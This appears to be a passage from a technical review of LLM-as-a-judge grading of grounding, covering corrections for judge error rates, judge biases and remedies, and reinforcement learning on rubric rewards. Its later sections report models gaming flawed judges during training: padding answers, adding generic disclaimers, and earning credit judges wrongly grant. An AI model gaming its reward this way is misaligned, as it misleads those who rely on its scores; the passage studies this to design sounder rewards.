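If this judge passes 50% of a model's answers, the corrected estimate is (0.5 + 0.6765 − 1) ÷ (0.7262 + 0.6765 − 1), which is 0.1765 ÷ 0.4027, or about 44%. A measured rate of 70% becomes 0.3765 ÷ 0.4027, or about 93%, so a measured gap of 20 points between two models becomes an estimated gap of about 50 points.

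*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

A judge's errors compress the range of measured rates, so the correction has to stretch it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw rate is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. With this judge, the change from too high to too low comes at a true rate of about 54%. A model with no grounded answers would still score 32%, and a model with only grounded answers would score 73%. Measured rates outside that range give impossible corrected estimates, below 0% or above 100%.

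The estimates are also uncertain, because the judge's error rates come from a small sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a formula for a 95% confidence interval. With the FACTS counts, the interval is roughly 25% to 59% for a measured rate of 50%, and 81% to 100% for a measured rate of 70%, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of new answers.

Almost nine-tenths of the variance at 50% comes from having only 68 ungrounded answers, so labelling more grounded answers would help very little. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend labelling a few answers of each kind first, then using the rest of the budget to label whichever kind narrows the interval most.

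### When error rates differ between models

The correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model it grades, which could easily be false. Suppose one model's errors are mostly wrong numbers, like "24 weeks" for the trial, and another's are mostly subtle overstatements, like "patients tolerated the drug well". A judge would probably catch more of the first model's errors, so a single correction would be wrong for at least one of the models.

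The published FACTS scores suggest that judges' error rates can differ from those measured on a human-rated sample. Each score averages the verdicts of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed 22 and 35 of the 68 ungrounded answers in the sample. At those rates, a model whose answers were all ungrounded would score about 42%, but o3 scored 36.2% and o4 mini 29.3%. The benchmark's rule against evasive answers could explain a few points of the gap, and the small sample could explain more. The judges may also have caught a larger share of these two models' errors than of the errors in the sample.

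A model with perfect grounding should score about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to that, at 74.2%, so its score does not show that a quarter of its answers were ungrounded.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using the same correction for different models can give badly wrong results. Mistral Large judged whether two models had answered biology questions correctly, so the test concerns correctness rather than grounding. The judge's quality, measured as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (the denominator of the correction), was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3.

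| Estimate | Gemma's lead over Qwen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 |
| Shared correction | −33.0 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 |

The shared correction produced a far worse estimate than no correction, and its confidence interval (−49 to −19 points) excluded the true value. Correcting each model separately removed most of the bias, but the resulting interval (−64 to +53 points) was too wide to be useful.

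PPI++, the last method in the table, starts from people's labels on a sample of the model's own answers and uses the judge only to adjust them:

> estimate = human pass rate in the sample + weight × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate in the sample)

Suppose people pass 80 of 100 sampled answers, and the judge passes 65 of the same 100 but only 60% of the full set, which suggests that the full set is a little worse than the sample. With a weight of 0.3 on the judge's difference, the estimate is 0.80 + 0.3 × (0.60 − 0.65), or 78.5%. A worse judge gets a lower weight, so with a useless judge the estimate relies only on the human labels.

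In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. PPI++ needs new human labels for each model. A shared correction is attractive because it avoids this extra labelling, but Fiedler argues that evaluators need some labels for each model anyway, to check whether sharing is justified. A shared correction can mislead even when that check is favourable. On mathematics questions, the judge's quality did not differ clearly between the models and their true accuracy was almost the same, yet the shared correction still produced a confident lead for Qwen.

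Evaluators who use the formula don't always have separate labels for each source. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers and listed constant error rates as a limitation.

### Where the errors come from

Many judges are lenient. Of the 13 combinations of judge and prompt that *The FACTS Leaderboard* tested, only GPT-5 with the second prompt caught more than half of the ungrounded answers. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash scored chatbot conversations too generously overall, by 0.17, although most of their criteria concerned qualities like helpfulness and naturalness. But GPT-6 Sol was too strict on RAGTruth, so an evaluator cannot assume that a judge is lenient.

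There is little evidence that automated judges make more errors on long sources. They might, because a judge has more text in which to overlook the relevant passage, but *The FACTS Leaderboard* doesn't break down its judges' errors by document length. Judges also do badly on short texts. FaithBench, the set of deliberately difficult summaries, draws on a collection of articles with a median length of about 217 words. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), the best judge tested on FaithBench without human-labelled examples in the prompt had a balanced accuracy of 68.8%, when guessing would give 50%.

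Judges also use what they already know, which is a particular problem for grounding. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether a candidate answer to a question matched a reference answer. They then replaced the references with wrong answers and wrote new candidates to match. A judge that followed its instructions would have been equally accurate both times. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because judges rejected candidates that agreed with the wrong reference.

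A grounding judge with this tendency could flag a summary for correctly reporting a claim in the document that the judge would rate as false, such as the claim that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. It could also pass a true claim that the document doesn't contain, such as the number of hospitals in the drug trial.

GPT-5 did much better, falling only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same questions. Reasoning seems to help, since the version of Qwen3 30B that reasons before answering fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the ordinary version fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. Asking a judge to think step by step, giving it examples or writing more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

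*Task Matters* (2025) reports less encouraging results for new models. Of the models it tested, GPT-5.2 had the largest drop in performance on one kind of task when the supplied text conflicted with what the model had learned in training. The paper suggests that this could make judges more biased, but it infers this from how the model performed tasks, whereas Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested judging directly.

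The concern that judges favour their own answers when scoring grounding goes further than the evidence. *Play Favorites* (2025) offers a statistical method for measuring this bias and includes faithfulness among the qualities judged. In the chatbot study, GPT-5.4 ranked its own answers first among those of seven models, but Gemini 3.5 Flash and a large Qwen model also ranked GPT-5.4 first, and both gave it higher scores than it gave itself. GPT-5.4's lead in its own scoring was smaller than the normal variation between runs, so Farinas and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out a bias. A more direct test would use human labels to compare the judge's error rate on its own answers with its error rate on other models' answers.

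Small changes to the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. The second FACTS prompt is a slightly modified version of the first, but switching to it increased the number of ungrounded answers GPT-5 caught from 19 to 46 and its false alarms from 18 to 69. On the same 320 answers, GPT-5's verdicts would have given a grounding rate of 88% with the first prompt and 64% with the second, while people put it at 79%. The change had the opposite effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash, reducing the number of ungrounded answers it caught from 23 to 7. Error rates therefore depend on both the judge and the prompt, and an evaluator who edits the prompt has to measure them again.

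Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, treat this instability as a sign that a verdict may be wrong. They put each criterion to the judge in six paraphrased prompts and give less weight to verdicts that change. Rubric scores then agreed more often with people about which of two answers was better, although the paper did not test grounding specifically. The method also cannot detect a mistake that the judge makes all six times.

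### Which remedies help

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three judges that were each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would be right about 90% of the time by majority vote. In practice their errors overlap. When Tamber and colleagues combined three judges with balanced accuracies of 73.2%, 77.5% and 79.5%, the vote scored 80.7%, whereas independent errors would have given roughly 86%. Adding a fourth judge, which scored 84.0% on its own, lowered the vote's score to 80.2%. In the RAGTruth test, a vote of three decision models did worse than the best of the three.

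A panel is more useful for checking that a ranking doesn't depend on one judge. The three judges used to evaluate the university chatbot ranked the models similarly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.96. For its closed-book questions, *The FACTS Leaderboard* found that a panel of three models gave the same relative rankings as Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, and it kept the single judge because that was simpler. But judges that agree on a ranking can still make the same errors.

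Human-labelled examples produced the largest gains. For each FaithBench summary to be judged, Tamber and colleagues' method, FaithJudge, prompts the model with nine other summaries of the same article, in which people have marked the hallucinations. The table compares each model's balanced accuracy under FaithJudge with its best result from three ordinary prompts.

| Judge | Without examples (%) | FaithJudge (%) |
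|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 68.8 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 77.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 | 60.8 |

When given examples, o3-mini-high caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 clean ones. At these error rates, correction would change a measured grounding rate of 50% to 46%, and one of 70% to 75%, so the uncorrected score would be much less misleading.

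The method requires people to annotate several answers about every document, which is practical for a fixed benchmark but not for new documents. Some of the gain probably comes from models making the same mistake about the same article, so the judge has already seen the error marked. General examples help less. On a set of chemistry exams, Rao and Callison-Burch found that adding five graded answers to the prompt raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong.

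Letting the judge answer "cannot tell" when it lacks evidence is sensible, but the evaluator then has to decide how to score that verdict. The software from Rao and Callison-Burch can skip the criterion, count it as zero, give partial credit or fail it. Counting it as zero is risky for a grounding penalty, because zero times a weight of −6 is zero. The response then loses no points, just as if the judge had found it fully grounded.

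*The FACTS Leaderboard* reports that adding an "unknown" grade improved its closed-book grader, but gives no figure. Liu and colleagues tested a related idea, in which one decision model passes the cases it is least sure about to another. On RAGTruth, this raised balanced accuracy by 2.0 points over the best single model. They used the same data to choose what share of cases to pass on, but choosing it on separate data lowered the results by about half a point at most.

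Both approaches depend on the judge's confidence being lower for verdicts that are likely to be wrong. Across all the error types in the study, GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts contained 69% of its errors. If a person reviewed only the verdicts below 90%, most of the errors would remain uncorrected.

Checking each claim separately helps weak judges more than strong ones. Averaged over four datasets, Llama 3.1 8B had a balanced accuracy of 67.8% when checking claims and at best 58.6% when judging whole summaries. GPT-4o did better on whole summaries, with up to 77.4% compared with 73.0% on claims. The prompts also differed, so splitting the text may not explain the whole gap. But narrow questions can work well. *FACTUM* (2026), a study of citation errors, asked an older Llama model only specific questions about whether a source supported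 a claim. The model's agreement with people (a kappa of 0.68) was nearly as high as people's agreement with each other (0.71).

A human audit can correct the verdicts as well as measure the errors. If people rechecked only the 115 answers that GPT-5 flagged in the FACTS sample, they would remove the 69 false alarms and raise accuracy from 72% to 93%. But the 22 answers that GPT-5 wrongly passed would remain, so the grounding rate would be 86% instead of 79%. An audit therefore has to include some of the answers that the judge passed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the judge reported no defects and people confirmed 23. There were no flags to recheck, and the correction formula would not have helped because it turns a measured defect rate of zero into an estimate of zero or less.

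For a gated grounding score, the audit should also check whether the whole answer deserved to fail, as well as whether the judge labelled individual sentences correctly, because the label for the whole answer is what enters the score. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points out that a judge can get most of its small decisions right even when they are combined wrongly.

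Correlation with human scores is a poor summary of an audit. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with people is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. Of the 54 judges tested on answer accuracy, 36 passed the paper's correlation test, but only 27 of those also passed its test of agreement with people. For a grounding judge, the most useful figures to publish are sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals and the number of human labels used to estimate each, so that readers can correct for the judge's errors themselves.

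## What models learn when they are trained on these scores

Developers also use rubric scores to train models, by making high-scoring answers more likely. Flaws in the rubric or the judge then do more harm than they would in an evaluation, because the model's answers drift towards whatever the flawed score rewards.

### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that it writes more answers like the high-scoring ones. The experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, often 16, and a judge scores each one against the rubric. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

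> advantage = (answer's score − average score in the group) ÷ standard deviation of scores in the group

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a group contains only Answers A and B, scored with the five-item rubric from the section on weights. B scores higher, so its advantage is +1 and A's is −1. Without the penalty for ungrounded claims, A would score higher, the signs would reverse, and training would make answers like A more likely.

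Only score differences within a group affect training, so dividing by the positive weights and crediting avoided faults give the same advantages. A criterion that gets the same verdict for every answer in the group has no effect. If all 16 summaries contain an invented claim, a flat penalty lowers every score equally, and the model learns nothing about grounding from it.

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways to score an answer. In one, the judge gives a verdict on each rubric item and a program adds up the weights. In the other, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. Training on the single rating produced somewhat better models, but with this method it is harder to see why an answer lost points.

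Gunjal and colleagues also tried removing all the pitfall items, which describe errors to avoid. The trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench questions with or without them. They suggest that the language models that wrote the rubrics were bad at anticipating the errors that matter. The pitfalls in their published training data are also worded inconsistently. One medical pitfall describes a fault ("Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection"), while a science pitfall describes the absence of one (the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility). The test without pitfalls used a different set of rubrics, so it is unclear whether this inconsistency affected the result.

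### Rewards that favour coverage

Mahmoud and colleagues found that absence-based items carry only 8.6% of the weight in RubricHub's rubrics, and they tested what happens when a model trains on such rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers throughout, but its grades did not affect the training.

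With the weak judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of newly earned credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. An audit of the weak judge before training would have understated the problem, because training pushes the model towards answers that the judge gets wrong.

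A language model sorted 53,447 of these wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. The last column of the table shows how each could arise with the trial summary.

| Judge's error | Share (%) | Possible case |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0 | Credits "gives the pain result for drug and placebo" when the answer gives only the drug's result |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6 | Credits "states that nobody over 75 enrolled" when the answer only calls for more research on older patients |
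| Matches too loosely | 29.4 | Credits "gives the number of dropouts" when the answer says that few patients dropped out |

The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions. None of the three categories specifically covers failing to notice an invented claim, the error that matters most for a grounding criterion. RubricHub has few items on which a judge could make that error.

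Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a way to decide, without a judge, when to stop training. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the method calculates how much less likely the model would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns what the rubrics require. It was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, whereas the weak judge's scores peaked at or near the end of training.

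The larger problem remained even with a better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge with the original model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original's on 78.4%. On a 1-to-7 scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model higher than the original for completeness (5.63 vs. 4.56), but lower for factual correctness (4.00 vs. 4.85) and much lower for conciseness (2.80 vs. 5.71).

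The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long. They satisfied 42.5% of the presence-based weight, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the absence-based weight, down from 51.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers such as advice to see a doctor, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without knowing more about the question.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that met more presence-based items tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a larger share of them (−0.01). The extra errors may come mostly from making more claims. A score based on the share of correct claims could miss this increase in errors, but a penalty for each incorrect claim would reflect it.

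This evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on rubrics with a different balance of items, so they can't show that the imbalance caused the decline. They also ran each set-up only once.

The judges without the rubric weren't neutral either, because they were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That is reasonable for medical advice, but the 78.4% preference for the original model may depend heavily on these instructions. Ryu and colleagues later used the same instructions to compare several of their own models with the original Qwen model. One of theirs won 20.7% of comparisons under these instructions and 88.6% under a different set.

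### Rewards for grounding alone

Rewarding only grounding causes the opposite problem. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with a document. For each prompt, two language models each drafted a list of required and optional points, and a third merged the lists. A judge then labelled every sentence of an answer for grounding and marked every point on the merged list as covered or missing.

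Their grounding score, *G*, is 1 if every sentence passes and 0 otherwise. Their coverage score, *C*, runs from 0 to 1. Required points earn up to 0.8, and optional points count only when all the required ones are present. The main rewards were:

> grounding only: *G*
>
> coverage only: *C*
>
> even split: 0.5*G* + 0.5*C*
>
> three-part sum: 0.5*G* + 0.4*C* + 0.1*P*

*P* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise.

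Averaged over four tests, the grounding-only reward raised Qwen's grounding from 0.214 to 0.412 but cut its coverage from 0.459 to 0.334. The coverage-only reward lowered grounding to 0.097 and raised coverage to 0.546. The reward that summed three parts raised both by less, grounding to 0.273 and coverage to 0.499.

These averages overstate how much the grounding-only reward reduced coverage. In one of the four tests, models write biographies from memory, and Qwen's coverage there fell from about 0.39 to below 0.05 under every reward, including the one for coverage alone. That fall accounts for about 70% of the drop in average coverage under the grounding-only reward.

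The trade-off is clearer on FACTS Grounding requests, which include a document for the model to work from. The table averages two judges' verdicts.

| Reward | Qwen: grounding | Qwen: coverage | DeepSeek: grounding | DeepSeek: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Grounding only | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Grounding, detail and preference | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
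| Even split | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Three-part sum | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Coverage only | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.86 |

On these requests, the grounding-only reward halved the number of factual sentences that Qwen wrote, from 9.5 to 4.6 per answer. In early runs with the same reward, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank so quickly that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for answers too short to judge.

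The trial summary shows why this happens. Suppose the pain result, enrolment, dropouts and duration are the four required points, and there are no optional ones.

| Answer | Grounding only | Coverage only | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| "The results are encouraging" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A complete, correct summary | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Under the grounding-only reward, a model that writes Answer B can't raise its score by adding the number of dropouts, and it loses the whole reward if it gets the number wrong. Under the even split, each required point adds 0.1 and the first bad sentence subtracts 0.5, so adding a correct fact raises the score, but guessing usually lowers the expected score. Further bad sentences don't lower the score any more, as with any flat penalty.

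The DeepSeek results suggest that grounding need not reduce coverage. With the even split, the model's answers to the FACTS requests were about as well grounded as with the grounding-only reward (0.78 against 0.76), and their coverage was higher (0.73 against 0.42). Wang and colleagues nevertheless prefer the three-part sum, largely because of its effect on other tasks. In a creative-writing test, the grounding-only reward cut Qwen's win rate against a fixed opponent from 0.208 to 0.108 and the even split cut it to 0.180, but the three-part sum raised it to 0.292. They also report that making grounding a gate on coverage hurt performance on unrelated tasks, but their results tables omit that version.

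The third row of the table adapts an earlier reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. According to Wang and colleagues, the original combined the accuracy of an answer's claims, the number of supported claims and a judge's preference between two answers. Their version replaces the accuracy part with *G*. It rewards every supported sentence, whether or not the user needs it, and both models covered less of the required content after training than before. Because of this change, their result does not test the original reward.

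### Penalising each sentence

Ryu and colleagues tested obvious fixes for rubrics that reward too much content. They trained the same Qwen2.5-7B model on RubricHub's medical prompts. In one run, they added two generic items to every rubric, one requiring everything in the answer to be necessary and the other requiring it to be factually correct. In another, they had a language model raise the weights of the existing absence-based items. They then used GPT-5.4 to measure precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

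| Reward | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) | Length (characters) | Preferred to original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1 |
| Two generic items added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3 |
| Absence-based weights raised | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 | 8.5 |
| Generic questions asked of each sentence | 33.8 | 47.7 | 4,312 | 44.0 |
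| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0 |

Neither repair improved precision much. In one example, the model trained only on coverage answered a question about an allergic cough, ended with "Stay well!" and then started the answer again several times.

FORK, their own method, replaces the usual coverage reward with a combination of precision and coverage:

> reward = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

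This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low. To decide which sentences are necessary, the judge first finds the sentences that satisfy each rubric item. The sentences that satisfy an item share one point of credit equally, so two sentences that repeat the same fact get half a point each. The judge then sets the minimum credit a sentence needs to count as necessary. A separate call checks whether each sentence is correct.

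In Answer A, sentences 1, 3 and 5 are correct and each satisfies a wanted item. The other five sentences satisfy none. Precision is 3/8, or 0.38, and coverage is 10/12, or 0.83, so the reward is 0.52. Answer B has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.67, so its reward is 0.80.

A simple average would be easier to exploit than the harmonic mean. An answer containing only "240 patients enrolled" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25. Its average is 0.63, slightly above Answer A's 0.60, but its harmonic mean is 0.40. Training with the simple average gave slightly higher precision than training with the harmonic mean (55.3% against 53.2%) but much lower coverage (26.2% against 32.5%).

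The comparison between the third and fifth rows of the table is the most useful for someone designing a penalty. Both rewards depend on whether the content is necessary and correct. Using these criteria as rubric items left precision at 27.6%. Applying them to every sentence and combining the results with coverage by the harmonic mean raised it to 47.7%.

The likely explanation is that GRPO trains on differences in reward between answers in the same group. A long answer almost always contains something unnecessary or wrong, so nearly every answer in a group fails an item that covers the whole answer. If each answer had a 5% chance of passing, all 16 would fail in 44% of groups, and the item would have no effect on training in those groups. Even when one answer passes, the item is only one of about 26 in an average RubricHub rubric. With a sentence-level score, deleting one bad sentence improves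 the reward, so answers in the same group nearly always get different scores.

Raising the weights of absence-based items has the same weakness, and it can't help with faults that no item covers. Instead of using a heavier fixed penalty, Ryu and colleagues had the judge set new weights after reading each answer, so two answers to the same prompt could be scored with different weights. Their result is therefore weak evidence against simply making penalties larger.

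They also tried replacing the two generic questions with lists of faults written for each prompt. Precision was 35.1% when a model wrote the lists before training and 39.3% when it rewrote them at every step, both lower than with the generic questions. Gunjal and colleagues found that prompt-specific items worked better for whole rubrics, but those items mostly list content that a response should include, which is easier to foresee than faults.

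Precision in this experiment measures more than accuracy. Deleting either the false claim about patients over 75 or the harmless remark about placebo effects would raise Answer A's reward from 0.52 to 0.57. A reward meant to prevent dangerous fabrications would need to score these two sentences differently.

The separate ratings for factual correctness, on a scale from 1 to 7, are also less impressive than the precision figures. The original model scored 4.90, the coverage-only model 3.77 and the FORK model 4.81. FORK therefore prevented most of the accuracy loss from coverage training, but it did not make the model more accurate than the original. Its gain in precision over the original probably comes from writing a larger share of necessary sentences.

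The judge also had no source document and relied on its own medical knowledge, so the experiment concerns factuality rather than grounding. The same formula could reward grounding if the judge checked each sentence against a supplied report.

### Rubrics that change during training

Another approach is to add criteria as the model develops new faults. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called OnlineRubrics. At each training step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one from the model being trained and one from an earlier version of it. It turns the differences into about eight new criteria, which are used alongside the human-written ones for that step. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, adding these criteria raised the trained model's win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%.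 Adding a fixed list of generic requirements instead lowered it to 44.4%.

Some of the new criteria concern evidence, such as one that allows only "evidence-backed details". However, the model that writes them is given only the prompt, the existing rubric and the two answers, and is told not to use its own knowledge. If only one summary of the drug trial said that patients slept better, the model could identify the difference but couldn't check the claim against the trial report. When Ryu and colleagues tested OnlineRubrics on medical prompts, precision was 26.8%, barely higher than with coverage alone. Factual correctness was slightly higher, at 4.05 compared with 3.77.

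Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write cited research reports. Before training, a language model searched the web for each question and wrote an initial rubric from the results. During training, it read the answers and the pages that the model being trained had found, then wrote new positive and negative criteria. These could catch answers that copied passages word for word from sources. A grounding criterion alone would reward such copying, because copied text always matches its source and so raises citation scores.

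To limit the rubric's growth, Shao and colleagues delete added criteria on which all the answers score the same and keep those on which scores differ most. They also reward citation quality separately. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. These benchmarks measure several qualities together, so the gain does not show how much the negative criteria or the citation reward improved grounding.

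A simpler method varies which criteria count. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to separate test questions. With a fixed medical rubric, the largest model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell 22 points from its peak.

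Yang and colleagues then left out a random selection of criteria at each step, the same ones for every answer in a group, so that a shortcut satisfying one criterion was no longer rewarded every time. With about half the criteria left out, the largest model scored 30.1% in medicine and 57.4% in science when graded by Claude late in training. With the fixed rubric, it scored 28.2% and 50.4%.

Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most had the opposite effect in medicine, lowering the late score to 27.0%. Yang and colleagues suggest that these may be the criteria the model is learning to exploit. When DR Tulu deletes criteria, it also favours retaining those that separate the answers, although it keeps adding new ones.

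Randomly omitting criteria could be a problem for a rubric with only one grounding item. If training ignores half the criteria at each step, it ignores that item in about half the steps, and in those steps the score does not penalise invented claims. Exempting the item from omission seems sensible, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

### Small models and model judges

All the models in these experiments are small by current standards. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated part of their study with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of wrongly earned credit grew about as much as it had with the 7-billion-parameter model. However, that test used only the weak judge and did not examine whether factual correctness also fell. Wang and colleagues trained nothing larger than 8 billion parameters, and Ryu and colleagues used a single 7-billion-parameter model. A larger model might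 add required content with fewer errors, because it has more factual knowledge and interprets documents more accurately, but it might also be better at finding poor answers that a judge scores highly.

The scores in all three main experiments also come from model judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel of judges with medical and science experts, and the individual judges' F1 scores ranged from 79% to 81%. Those comparisons used answers from GPT-4 models, which had not trained on the study's rubrics. Wang and colleagues used the same judge prompt for training and testing, so some of their gains may reflect answers that suit that prompt.

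Judge errors during training matter more for grounding than for coverage, because judges often miss ungrounded claims. Suppose a judge notices wrong numbers but overlooks exaggeration. Training could teach a model to replace "the trial lasted 24 weeks" with "patients tolerated the drug well". The reported grounding rate would rise, even with a second judge that had the same weakness, although the answers still made unsupported claims.

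A more convincing experiment would train a larger model on requests that include documents, penalise each unsupported sentence and reward coverage separately. People would then check the answers against the documents, without knowing whether each answer was written before or after training.
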